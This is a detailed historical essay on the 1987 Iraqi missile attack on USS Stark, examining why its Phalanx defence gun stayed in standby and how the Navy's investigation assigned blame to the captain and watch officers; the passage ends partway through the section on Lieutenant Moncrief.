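# Accountability for not enabling automatic defences in the attack on USS Stark, 1987

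## The attack of 17 May 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi military aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, a United States Navy frigate on patrol in international waters in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. Hunt and Arevalo (2022), writing for the Navy's history command, call the attack the deadliest on a US Navy ship since the Vietnam War. Stark's last defence against such missiles was the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that can shoot them down automatically. Naval documents call it CIWS, for close-in weapon system. The gun was in standby and never fired, and the crew used no other weapon.

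Within days, people were asking who on the American side was to blame. On 19 May the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that the ship had queried the plane and that the attack came immediately afterwards; a week later he called it a "sneak attack". A news report in Time on 7 June 1987 contrasted his statements with Pentagon records, which showed that two American ships nearby had told Stark the plane was bearing down on her six minutes before her crew sent a first warning. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who ran the Navy's formal investigation, attributed the losses to serious command deficiencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, and the Navy disciplined the ship's officers. In May 1988 the U.S. Naval Institute was still asking in its journal, *Proceedings*, whether the fault lay with the captain, his watch officer, the admiral commanding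 in the Gulf, or a habit of discounting the threat throughout the force.

Most of what is known about the minutes before the hits comes from Sharp's report of 12 June 1987 (the Sharp report). The Department of the Navy (2018) released it under the Freedom of Information Act with most of the names and nearly all of Sharp's opinions blacked out. The other official account of the time is the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987; the House staff report). The committee's staff were in Bahrain during Sharp's hearings, but Stark's senior officers, on their lawyers' advice, declined to make statements to them. The staff interviewed only enlisted men, which is why the U.S. Naval Institute treated Sharp's account as more authoritative.

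### The tanker war

Iraq and Iran had been at war since 1980, and by the mid-1980s each was trying to stop the oil exports that paid for the other's army. Iran had cut Iraq off from the Gulf early in the war, so Iraqi oil left through Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, neutral states that also helped to fund the Iraqi war effort. *The Tanker War Part 2* (2025), from the history blog Naval Gazing, explains that Iran's oil facilities lay close to Iraqi territory and that the tankers serving them were easy targets for French-built Exocet missiles. Iran in turn attacked ships trading with the Arab states. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988) cites United Nations figures of 37 attacks on ships in 1984, 50 in 1985, 84 in 1986 and 169 in 1987. About three-quarters of the ships attacked were tankers.

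American warships patrolled the sea lanes to keep them open. On 7 March 1987 the Reagan administration also agreed to put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, which entitled them to Navy protection, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's review of the Navy's year. The escorts did not begin until July. In May, Stark was on a radar picket station, a patrol area from which a ship watches the surrounding air and sea by radar.

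Iraqi flights over the Gulf were routine. The U.S. Naval Institute counted 330 Iraqi air force missions against shipping in the nine months before the attack. They struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraq was practically an ally, and Kuwait, whose tankers the Navy was about to escort, was supporting Iraq. American operators aboard AWACS radar planes watching the Gulf therefore labelled Iraqi attack flights "strike support" rather than "hostile". *USS Stark incident*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes President Reagan as saying after the attack, "We've never considered them hostile at all".

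Iraqi pilots were considered friendly but could still endanger American ships. Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the Middle East Force (the American ships in the Gulf, including Stark), said in an oral history quoted in MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark* (2026) that the Iraqis followed no identification procedure: "It was simply a blind shot." When Stark joined the force, a staff officer told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The Sharp report also lists more recent warnings. Iraqi aircraft flew "ship attack profiles", the flight pattern used to hunt ships, in the central Gulf on 13 and 14 May. Stark's captain attended an intelligence briefing about those flights on 16 May, and Iraqi pilots flew two more on the morning of the 17th.

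Three days before the attack, a Mirage had also approached another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz. When it came within 39 miles, the crew radioed the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, the U.S. Naval Institute reports, they turned the ship broadside so that her weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff launcher, which releases a cloud of radar-reflecting material to decoy incoming missiles. The pilot never turned toward the ship.

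The Americans regarded aircraft like the one that came south on 17 May as being on their side, but they also knew that the pilots were careless about their targets. Much of the dispute over blame is about which of these two facts the watch on Stark should have given more weight.

### Who could order what

Captain Glenn Brindel commanded the Stark and had authority to use all its weapons. The crew operated the weapons and monitored the ship's sensors from the combat information centre. Because a captain cannot be there all day, he designates qualified officers in writing as tactical action officers, and the one on watch may use the weapons in his absence. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was the tactical action officer on watch on the evening of the attack.

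Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, the executive officer and Brindel's second in command, was not part of the watch that evening but had authority over it. According to the Sharp report, the ship's written orders allowed him to direct the tactical action officer in time of danger or emergency. He could also relieve Moncrief, and was supposed to if he judged it necessary. Brindel, Moncrief and Gajan could therefore each have brought up the ship's defences, Gajan by instructing Moncrief or taking his place.

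Under Moncrief, an ensign was serving as both the centre's watch officer and weapons control officer, but he was not sitting at the weapons control console. Enlisted operators ran the individual radars. One fire control technician was responsible for both the Phalanx and a fire-control radar, which is used to aim weapons.

Stark was in Condition III, a state of readiness with about a third of the crew on watch at battle stations. Condition III has two warning levels, White and the higher Yellow. Sharp found that Brindel believed Yellow was in force, while Moncrief, the ensign and the petty officer in charge of the air picture believed it was White. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ensign had not started up the weapons console because he thought the ship was in White.

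### The evening

Sharp's times are local and approximate. His team had to reconcile clocks from several sources. Another frigate, USS Stephen W. Groves, had recorded the radio traffic, and in places the team moved the Groves times forward by a minute to fit events on Stark. The Sharp report still contains one-minute discrepancies. One finding puts the aircraft's turn toward the ship at 2105, while another implies 2106, and the captain leaves the bridge at 2057 in the findings but at 2058 in the summary. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987) reported the Pentagon's account of a separate joint inquiry with Iraq, in which the times are an hour later throughout. The order of events is fairly secure, but the times are too imprecise to support an argument that depends on half a minute.

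Stark's crew had more than an hour's notice of the aircraft. An AWACS plane picked it up at about 2000, and Coontz, then in port in Bahrain, relayed the contact to Stark by data link as track number 2202. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Brindel knew of it by 2005, when the aircraft was about 200 nautical miles away. At about 2015 he stopped in the combat information centre, where the watch told him that an Iraqi aircraft was over water and heading south. He told Moncrief to watch it closely and reminded him that recent Iraqi sorties had come further south. He then left and did not return until after the first missile struck.

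The ship spent much of the next hour testing her engines, beginning a full-power run at about 2024 on a course of 300 degrees. Brindel was on the bridge from about 2031. Naval Gazing describes him as preoccupied with an upcoming inspection. By about 2045 he knew that the Iraqi aircraft was some 120 nautical miles to the north-west, flying a ship attack profile toward Stark. At about 2055 he asked why the combat information centre had no radar picture of it, when Coontz had been reporting its position every few minutes. The engineers told him that the power run had been short and not entirely successful, and at about 2057 he left the bridge for his cabin. A petty officer reached over a colleague's shoulder and switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting. The aircraft appeared at about 2058, 70 miles out, but nobody told Brindel.

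The Phalanx had no operator by this time. The technician responsible for it had gone to the toilet at about 2050, with permission from the senior technician on watch but without telling Moncrief or the ensign. A sailor went to look for him at about 2104, but his place was still empty when the missiles hit.

At about 2101 the petty officer in charge of the air picture matched the new radar contact to track 2202 and prepared to take notes. Ships had to file a report whenever they warned an unidentified aircraft, and the Sharp report describes the watch as organising itself to collect the data. The watch assumed that the Iraqi aircraft would fly harmlessly past, and at first expected it to come no closer than 11 nautical miles. A minute later the petty officer told Moncrief that it would pass within four nautical miles. In that same minute, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's timeline, Stark's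 sensors detected the aircraft's radar, which locked on to the ship for several seconds. According to the Pentagon's milder account in the Los Angeles Times, the crew noticed the radar when the aircraft was 27 miles away and judged that the pilot was searching, not aiming.

At about 2103, when the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, the petty officer asked Moncrief for permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief said, "No, wait."

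Gajan walked in at about 2104 to talk to Moncrief about administrative business, saw that he was busy, and waited near the chart table. Sharp found that Gajan did nothing to inform himself of the tactical situation. Around this time Bernsen's headquarters asked by radio whether Stark was following track 2202. Someone on Stark answered yes and identified the track as an Iraqi F-1.

The pilot turned toward the ship at about 2105, at a range of 32.5 nautical miles. On a radar screen, such a turn appears as a constant bearing and a falling range, which means that the two craft will meet. Nobody in the combat information centre noticed this, and for about two minutes the watch continued to treat the aircraft as one that would pass by.

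The American team that went to Baghdad did not interview the pilot, so his beliefs are known only second-hand. According to the Pentagon account summarised by the Los Angeles Times, his superiors said that he relied on his radar alone in the dark and thought the ship was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping, and was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. American tracking data put Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside that zone (Sharp's figure was 20). The type of aircraft is also disputed. The official identification is a Mirage F1 fighter, but the aviation historian Tom Cooper, in *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate*, and several later writers reject this. Most of them think it was a Falcon 50 business jet that Iraq had modified to carry two Exocets.

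The Iraqi pilot fired the first missile at about 2107, from 22.5 nautical miles. Stark's forward lookout reported a bright light on the horizon, which was first identified as a surface vessel. In the same minute, Moncrief saw on radar that the aircraft had turned. He told the ensign to call the captain and the petty officer to start warning the aircraft. The ensign rang Brindel's cabin and got no reply, then tried the bridge, but Brindel was not there either. Sharp's summary, however, places him in his cabin until the first missile hit. Moncrief then sent the ensign to the weapons console, where Gajan was sitting. The ensign had to ask Gajan to get up before he could sit down and begin starting the system.

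At about 2108 the pilot fired again, from 15.5 nautical miles. At almost the same moment Stark made its first radio call, asking an "unknown aircraft" to identify itself, and a second call followed 37 seconds later. Neither used the wording prescribed by the force's standing orders. The pilot's superiors said that he understood English and was monitoring the international channels but heard nothing. Hearing the calls could have made little difference by then, because the first missile was already in the air and the second was leaving the aircraft or had left. The call that the petty officer had wanted to make at 2103 would have reached the pilot about four minutes before he fired the first missile.

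The crew did get one countermeasure ready. An electronic warfare operator asked to go on deck to arm the chaff launchers, did so in about 45 seconds and came back, but nobody fired them. At about 2109 the lookout reported an inbound missile. His warning reached the bridge and a sailor on the telephone circuit in the combat information centre, but not Moncrief, who was in the same room as the sailor. A technician locked a fire-control radar on to the aircraft, now about 10 nautical miles away. An officer had begun telling Bernsen's headquarters that the Iraqi aircraft had locked on to Stark twice when the transmission broke off.

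The first missile struck the port side at about 2109, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later. According to the Pentagon account, the launches were 70 seconds apart, but the second missile had seven fewer miles to fly. The bridge sounded general quarters, the call that sends the whole crew to battle stations, only after the first hit. Brindel reached the combat information centre from his cabin at about the moment the second missile hit.

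The first missile's warhead failed to explode, but the missile broke up as it went through the ship and spread burning propellant, which the Sharp report estimated at about 300 pounds. The second missile brought in the same amount and detonated about three feet inside the hull. Sharp's investigators judged the first missile more damaging because it carried the fire deeper, while part of the second missile's energy vented back out through the side. The U.S. Naval Institute attributed the casualties to the second missile. That is hard to reconcile with the recovery team's findings in the chief petty officers' quarters, where heat or flame from the first missile appeared to have killed three men.

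All 37 of the dead were enlisted sailors, and searchers found most of the bodies in one sleeping compartment. Five men went into the sea through the hole in the side or near it, and rescuers picked them all up alive the next morning. Fires kept flaring up for up to two days. The crew, with help from other ships, saved Stark without losing anyone else, and even severe critics of the watch have praised that effort.

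Stark held her course of 300 degrees from the first radar contact until the second hit. Nobody turned the ship to bring more weapons to bear on the aircraft, although the crew of Coontz had turned theirs for that purpose three days earlier. Sharp found that Gajan, Moncrief and the ensign gave no order to assign a weapon or to engage. The ship had anti-aircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun, .50-calibre machine guns, chaff launchers and the Phalanx, which stayed in standby throughout.

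## What state the Phalanx gun was in

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that his crew were switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. On his account, the crew had deliberately kept the gun one step short of firing by itself and then ran out of time. Sharp concluded in June that the gun had no operator and that nobody had prepared it to fire or even switched it to manual. How much the two accounts differ depends on what the gun does in each setting.

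### From search to firing

Navies began to look seriously for weapons like Phalanx after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in October 1967. Until then, according to the naval weapons site NavWeaps, fleets had prepared to shoot down manned aircraft and had no real defence against a small, fast missile flying low over the water. General Dynamics adapted an Army anti-aircraft gun, and the US Navy put the first production models on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea in 1980. Stark must have carried the early model, Block 0, because the Navy did not deploy the next one until 1988. After Exocets hit several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, the Navy wanted to find out how Block 0 would cope with such missiles. It mounted one on a test ship in November 1983 and spent a year testing it against many kinds of targets.

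The gun and its two radars sit on a single mount. The upper radar turns 90 times a minute to search for targets, and the lower one tracks a chosen target and aims the gun. The ship supplies little more than electricity, cooling water and its heading. The six-barrelled gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute, and the early models held 990 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

NavWeaps describes the firing sequence in detail. The search radar picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles, and the gun's computer begins to plot its path. The computer then applies three tests:

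- Is the object getting closer?
- Could it hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
- Does its speed fall between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust?

The computer discards anything moving away and ranks the remaining objects by threat. It ignores the coded radio signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, so it treats a friendly aircraft that meets the three tests as a target.

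The tracking radar locks on to an incoming missile at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two miles. The radar then tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun until the rounds hit the missile, a method called closed-loop spotting. The rounds contain no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so that the airflow tears it apart. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up, and it can then turn to the next target.

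The Los Angeles Times put the Exocet's speed at about 600 miles an hour. At that speed, a missile covers 10 nautical miles in about 70 seconds and the last two in about 14. Someone who waited until the gun was ready before considering whether to fire would have less than 15 seconds.

### Standby, manual and automatic

In automatic mode, the computer runs the whole engagement unless the operator stops it. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an official fact sheet, lists evaluating threats, firing, checking whether the target has been destroyed, and ceasing fire among the gun's automatic functions. Someone still has to select the mode beforehand and make sure the gun has ammunition.

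In manual mode, the computer does the same work but only recommends firing, and the operator decides whether to fire. Sharp calls this setting "AAW Manual", where AAW stands for anti-air warfare. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a section of a Navy training manual on a ship armed like Stark, lists the same two settings, automatic and manual. In the Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, officials said that a Phalanx in manual mode would not have fired at the missiles, but that its radar should have tracked them and set off alarms.

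In standby, the gun has power but cannot engage targets. An operator must first switch it to manual or automatic mode, normally from a remote panel in the combat information centre. A second panel near the gun is mainly for checking that the system works.

Switching the gun from manual to automatic is quick. One official told the Los Angeles Times that the gun would have worked "if they had flipped the switch to automatic". It is less clear how long a 1987 gun took to come out of standby. Naval Gazing describes standby as a way of warming the gun up, which suggests that the gun needed some time to become ready. The public version of the Sharp report gives no time for either change, and censors blacked out several of the findings around the one on the gun's setting. Moncrief had about two minutes between noticing the aircraft's turn and the first hit. It is therefore uncertain whether someone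 who had gone straight to the panel could have made the gun ready in time.

### The conflicting accounts

| Account | Earlier setting | Last change before the first hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brindel, in the Los Angeles Times, May 1987 | Manual | The crew were switching from manual to automatic |
| Sharp report, June 1987 | Standby | None; the gun never reached manual |
| U.S. Naval Institute, May 1988 | Off | Moncrief put it in standby at about 2108, and it began to search |

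Brindel's account is the weakest of the three on what happened that night. He told a press conference that he was in the ship's command centre during the raid. Sharp, relying partly on Brindel's own testimony, found that he was not there until after the first hit, so he could not have seen anyone at the Phalanx panel before then. Brindel also said that two or three minutes passed between the second radio warning and the lookout's sighting of the missile, whereas Sharp put those events about a minute apart.

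He was not necessarily lying. He spoke before Sharp's formal hearings opened and mentioned having talked to some of the crew, so he may have been repeating what they told him. He also said that the ship normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might fire on low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. That could have been the usual practice even if the ship did not follow it on 17 May, since Sharp's finding covers only the attack.

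Brindel's version nevertheless shaped the first week of discussion. On 21 May, The Press had asked in a headline whether the weapons were off (*Frigate's weapons turned off?*, 1987), but others took the manual setting as given. On 24 May a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel for keeping the gun on "remote-manual". Pentagon officials also started from his account but found it puzzling, because alarms should have sounded if the gun was in manual, and Brindel said he had received no such warning. One official called this "troubling" and said that the investigators were starting there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, Sharp's team told the Pentagon on 22 May that it had narrowed its initial inquiry to the status of the Phalanx.

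If the gun was in standby, its silence is much less puzzling, because the crew had not switched it to a setting in which it should have warned them. That counts in favour of Sharp's finding, but a fault or missiles approaching along the edge of the gun's blind zone could also explain the silence.

Sharp also had better evidence than Brindel did on 20 May. His team questioned the participants at formal hearings and compared their testimony with recordings and documents. He called on technical specialists to help determine the "operational status, and operational modes employed" of a list of systems on the night of the attack. The censors removed the names of those systems, but the Phalanx was very probably one of them. In finding 66, citing two exhibits, he wrote that the gun was in standby "during the entire attack", and that neither the tactical action officer nor a fire control technician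 switched it to manual. His summary describes the gun as "still in stand-by" when the aircraft attacked, which implies that it had been in that mode for some time.

The U.S. Naval Institute disagreed with Sharp on two points. It wrote that the gun was "turned off" until Moncrief put it in standby at about 2108, in the same minute as the radio warnings. It also wrote that the gun began to search for targets even in standby, though nothing indicated that it detected the missiles. The institute gave no source for either detail, and its chronology otherwise follows Sharp's closely. "Turned off" may be loose wording for a gun that was not ready. If it was literal, the gun was even less ready to fire than Sharp found, because the first missile was already on its way when Moncrief turned the power on. Naval Gazing repeats the late switch to standby, but it is weak evidence because it was written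 38 years afterwards.

A Pentagon statement in early June gives Brindel only weak support. Its summary of the joint inquiry with Iraq described Stark as patrolling with "all weapons systems operational", the Los Angeles Times reported. But the summary did not specify whether the Phalanx was on, and the team that wrote it had not assessed the crew or the ship's equipment. A gun in standby can still be called operational if it would work once someone set it up.

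Sharp's account is the best supported, and the U.S. Naval Institute's differs from it only over when the gun entered standby and what it did there. In both, the gun never got past standby. People often describe the failure as not switching the Phalanx to automatic, which makes the gun sound closer to firing than it was. Someone had to go to the panel, bring the gun out of standby, and then either select automatic or stay there to give the order to fire. The ship may also have needed to turn. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that she "did not maneuver into position" to use the gun. Nobody had done any of this when the first missile hit.

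### Why nobody changed the setting

The simplest explanation for the gun's state is that the Phalanx operator had left the room. He had been gone since about 2050, some 19 minutes before the first missile hit, and had left before Stark's own radar picked up the Iraqi aircraft. The senior fire control technician, who had let him go, sent a sailor to find him about a minute before the aircraft turned toward the ship. The Sharp report gives no reason for the timing, so it is impossible to tell whether the technician was worried about the aircraft or just thought the operator had been away too long.

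The absence also left more work for the senior technician, who remained. The missing man was responsible for a fire-control radar as well as the Phalanx. Sharp identifies this radar as the combined antenna system in his detailed findings, but names a different one in his summary without explaining the difference. The senior technician found the Iraqi aircraft on the combined antenna system at about 2107 and later locked on to it. He therefore seems to have been doing his colleague's radar work during the only minutes when anyone might have thought of the Phalanx. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he was the only weapons console operator on watch in the room.

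The Phalanx operator's absence only partly explains why the gun was not in manual or automatic. Moncrief did not know the operator had left, and would have found out as soon as he ordered the change. According to the findings that the Navy released, he gave no such order, and his last instructions concerned the captain, the radio warnings, the weapons control console and the chaff launchers. If the operator had been in his seat, he might have changed the setting himself or suggested it to Moncrief, and he could have carried out an order at once. An order was less likely, because until about 2107 the officers expected the aircraft to fly past.

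Other weapons on Stark were also unready. Condition III was supposed to mean that men were at every weapon and sensor station, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. But the .50-calibre machine guns were not loaded, and the gunner's mate assigned to one of them was lying down. With the watch in that state, the Phalanx would stay in standby unless someone thought to change it, so nobody had to decide to leave it there.

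### The gun's maintenance record

Rumours that the Phalanx was broken began almost immediately. Unnamed Navy technicians said Stark had left port with the gun needing an unavailable computer part. An official told the Los Angeles Times that he had no evidence of this, and pointed out that the ship's routine readiness report on the day of the attack had listed no problem with the Phalanx.

Sharp's findings later showed that the gun had intermittently failed one of its standard tests, systems operability test number five. The cause was a wrongly connected wire in the elevation resolver circuitry, which measures how high the gun is pointing. The fault was still there when Stark sailed on the morning of 17 May. Brindel and the head of the ship's combat systems department both knew about the test failures but did not file a casualty report, the message a ship sends its superiors when equipment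 has failed or is not working properly.

Brindel gave Sharp two reasons for not reporting the gun as faulty. His combat systems officer had told him that it worked in "Battle Short", a mode that overrides protective cut-offs so that equipment keeps running in combat despite a fault. The crew had also ordered a replacement for the component they thought was defective. Neither reason is absurd, since a captain might well hesitate to report a gun as faulty when his specialist had told him it would work in a fight. But the crew had apparently misdiagnosed the fault. If the trouble was a misconnected wire, the new part would probably not have fixed it, and a report might have brought in someone who could find the real cause.

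The technicians' rumour was thus partly right, because the gun had a fault and a part was on order. The readiness report was poor evidence against the rumour, since the captain had chosen not to report the fault. Stark had also filed no casualty report on the automatic detection and tracking equipment for its air-search radar, which was out of commission.

The crew had also fallen behind on calibration. Before relying on a Phalanx in action, a crew fires a short burst to check its aim, which the Navy calls a pre-action calibration. The maintenance instructions required this every month, but Stark's crew had not done it or fired the gun for training since 22 March, eight weeks before the attack. Sharp attributed this at least partly to members of the crew mistakenly believing that they could fire the gun for calibration or training only in an area approved for gunnery. That belief would have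 seriously hindered a crew on patrol in the Gulf, where the force's standing orders contained no procedure for requesting gunnery targets because none were available.

In the weeks of 27 April and 4 May, the crew completed all but three of the scheduled maintenance tasks on the combat systems, so the ship does not appear to have neglected maintenance altogether. The overdue calibration and the unexplained test failures are more troubling together than either would be alone, because the fault was in a circuit that the gun needs for aiming, and for eight weeks nobody had fired the gun to check where its rounds went.

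Even so, the fault does not explain why the gun did not fire. No finding that the Navy released links the fault to the choice of standby mode, and the U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was inoperable. The official who told the Los Angeles Times that it would have fired in automatic mode added that this did not mean it was "fully functional in all modes". Even if it had fired, it might have missed the missiles.

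Brindel increasingly blamed the equipment. On 20 May he said that the ship's defences were fully operational and that the crew had lacked time to use them. By November, in a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he conceded "deficiencies in the watch" but argued that they were not a primary cause, because the ship's "radars and electronics did not function as advertised". That argument is stronger for the sensors that should have detected the missiles than for the Phalanx, because the crew never put the gun into a mode in which its faults could have made a difference.

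## The Navy's case against the captain and his officers

Sharp had rejected Brindel's explanation months before Brindel published it. In June he concluded that Stark's equipment was good enough to defend her and that her officers had failed to keep her able to use it. His report led to all the punishments that followed.

### The two investigations

General George Crist, the Marine who headed US Central Command, appointed Sharp on 19 May. Sharp, who commanded a group of cruisers and destroyers from Charleston, reached Bahrain with six other officers the next evening. According to the Navy Department's published report, he held formal hearings from 26 May to 5 June aboard two ships that Stark lay alongside. He began on La Salle, the flagship of the Middle East Force, although he also had to examine the force's own briefings and orders.

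He designated four men as parties to the investigation: Brindel, Gajan, Moncrief and the ensign. In a formal Navy investigation, a party is someone whose conduct may be in question. A party can have a lawyer, hear the evidence, question witnesses and call his own, much as a defendant can. All four gave evidence, and Sharp's findings refer to more than 400 pages of testimony and about 140 exhibits.

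The officers themselves supplied many of the most damaging facts, so they could dispute what those facts meant but could hardly deny them. Sharp cited Brindel's testimony for what Brindel knew at 2045 and for his decision not to report the faulty Phalanx. He also cited Moncrief on when he noticed the aircraft's turn, and Gajan on his own failure to find out what was going on.

The House staff spent about three days in Bahrain and published a 30-page report on 13 June, the day after Sharp signed his. Brindel made no statement to them there, but he gave congressional investigators a two-page written statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Promising Career Goes Down in Flames*. He wrote that he had never had reason to doubt the watch's ability to defend the ship.

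Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012) reprints the Miami Herald's coverage of the House staff report. Les Aspin, the committee's chairman, concluded from the evidence that the crew should have radioed a warning much sooner and should have turned the ship broadside to bring all her radars and weapons into use. Sharp's findings support both criticisms. A congressman investigating the attack had also told the Herald that Moncrief twice dismissed a petty officer's suggestion to warn the pilot, but the Navy's released findings record only one refusal, the "No, wait" at 2103.

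The House staff interviewed only enlisted men, so they could learn what the officers did and said, but not what the officers knew or expected. This makes the staff report a weaker basis for accusing anyone of neglect. Its conclusion was also more modest than Sharp's. The staff wrote that the crew could not have ruled out a hit, although better action could have made one less likely.

### What Sharp concluded

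Sharp's report contains findings of fact, opinions and recommendations. The findings describe what happened and cite the evidence for each point. The opinions are what he inferred from those facts, including who was at fault, and the recommendations are what he thought the Navy should do. The Naval Justice School (2016) describes the main purpose of such an investigation as informing the officer who ordered it and those who review it, and nothing in the report amounted to a verdict.

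Most of the report's opinions are still withheld, though most of its findings are public. The Navy released a censored version on 15 October 1987, and reporters and the U.S. Naval Institute quoted several opinions from it. In the copy released in 2018, the censors blacked out all of the roughly 40 numbered opinions. They also removed six of the seven items in the last group of recommendations, leaving only a proposal to claim damages from Iraq. The missing six probably include Sharp's recommendations about the officers. His reasoning about blame is therefore available mainly in short quotations and an executive summary, in which he was fairly blunt about Moncrief and Gajan.

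Sharp thought the rules of engagement were "sufficient" for the crew to warn the aircraft and then defend the ship before taking a hit. He also thought the weapons and sensors were adequate. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have protected the ship from the first hit. Together, these opinions imply that the failure lay with the people, not the rules or the equipment. The Miami Herald quoted the October version as describing a "total collapse" of the ship's fighting capabilities that set off a "cascade of failures".

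His findings on firefighting strengthen the case because they show that the crew had prepared thoroughly for damage. Each of the ship's three repair parties had 24 fully qualified men where the manning document required 18 or 19. The ship carried 34 sets of breathing apparatus against an allowance of 18, and 331 of the canisters that supply them against an allowance of 108. The crew had completed 96 per cent of the quarter's damage-control maintenance, and Navy inspectors checked five of those jobs after the attack and found them all satisfactory. Since Brindel's crew could evidently reach a high standard, it seems more likely that the officers had given the air defences too little attention than that the crew was generally poor.

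One of the charges against Brindel looks too broad. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sharp's investigators accused him of "laxness", but under his command Stark had won eight of the nine excellence awards in her area. The record better supports the narrower accusation that he let one kind of readiness decline.

### Responsibility and dereliction

Naval officials defended the case against Brindel with two arguments, which they sometimes mixed. One was that a captain answers for everything that happens on his ship. Under Navy Regulations, his responsibility for his command is absolute unless a competent authority relieves him of it, and he stays responsible for what his officers do with any authority he delegates. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* said the bottom line was that "the commanding officer is responsible for his ship."

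This kind of responsibility doesn't depend on fault. It is enough to justify replacing a captain whose ship has failed, even if he did nothing wrong himself, but it does not make him guilty of an offence. For that, the Navy needed dereliction of duty, which is a crime under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The Manual for Courts-Martial in force in 1987 required a prosecutor to prove three things:

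- The accused had a particular duty.
- He knew of it, or reasonably should have.
- He failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

Neglect meant taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Culpable inefficiency meant inefficiency without a reasonable excuse. The manual made an exception for ineptitude, so someone who genuinely tried to do his duty but was not good enough at it had not committed the offence.

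The prosecutor did not have to prove that the failure caused any harm. An officer who neglected the ship's defences would be guilty even if the missiles would have hit the ship anyway, so doubts about whether the Phalanx could have stopped an Exocet would not have been a complete defence for any of the three men.

### Brindel

The central opinion about Brindel, which the Los Angeles Times published in November, is that he "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and so allowed anti-air readiness to "disintegrate" until the watch could not defend the ship. "Disintegrate" implies a decline over weeks, and the best evidence for that decline comes from before 17 May. A firing of the Phalanx was overdue, and Brindel had not reported the two equipment faults. The ship's own reports also indicated that her crew had not locked a fire-control radar on to any aircraft since joining the Middle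 East Force.

The confusion over whether the ship was in Yellow or White may be the most significant fact, because neither an Iraqi pilot nor a faulty radar could have caused it. A captain's readiness orders are of little use if his watch does not know them. He could have discovered the confusion by asking one question when he visited the combat information centre at 2015.

Brindel's movements that evening are weaker evidence than they first seem. Military officials told the Los Angeles Times that by leaving the bridge when he knew an Iraqi jet was within 120 miles, he had relied on the judgement of his subordinates. But captains have to rely on their subordinates, and Brindel had certified in writing that both Moncrief and the ensign were qualified. He had also told Moncrief to watch the aircraft closely. In his written statement he said he had left the bridge to go to the bathroom and had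 just paused at his desk when the first missile hit. That would explain why nobody answered when the ensign rang his cabin.

It is harder to excuse the captain for leaving at 2057 without finding out why his ship still had no radar picture of an aircraft he knew was flying an attack profile towards her. The watch was partly to blame for not calling him when the radar picked up the aircraft a minute later, but a prudent captain would probably still have waited, or rung down from his cabin.

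Brindel conceded to the San Diego Union that the crew's attention during the engine test "had been less than what you would want" in those waters, although he denied that he and Gajan had been wholly absorbed in the test. The Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted* reported the interview, in which he also complained that the Atlantic Fleet allowed such tests in the Gulf when the Pacific Fleet did not. His complaint is reasonable but does little to excuse him, because if the test was distracting his crew, he was the person best placed to notice and call it off.

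The captain plainly had a duty to keep the ship ready and certainly knew of it, so the legal argument would have been about whether he neglected it. A defence lawyer could have pointed to the awards, the qualified watch and the instruction to Moncrief. The prosecution could have cited the unfiled reports, the overdue firing and the confusion over Yellow and White, and argued that a careful captain would not have missed all of them.

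### Moncrief

Sharp criticised Moncrief for dismissing the danger. He wrote in his summary that Moncrief gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an indiscriminate attack, even though the aircraft was known to be able to fire Exocets. Sharp put the missile's nominal range at 38 nautical miles.

That figure makes Moncrief's decision at 2103 look worse. The aircraft was 43 miles away when he told the petty officer to wait, and 32.5 miles away about two minutes later, so it must have come within range of the ship at about 2104. A warning at 2103 would have been the last the crew could have sent while the pilot was still too far away to shoot. Moncrief gained nothing by waiting, on the evidence the Navy has released.

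Moncrief must have known that warnings were expected. When Stark joined the force, a staff officer told her officers that ships had to identify themselves to unknown aircraft to reduce the risk of an indiscriminate attack. The petty officer's request was also routine. Moncrief could have agreed to it without believing that the Iraqi pilot was hostile, so the general view of Iraqi pilots as friendly is a poor excuse for refusing.

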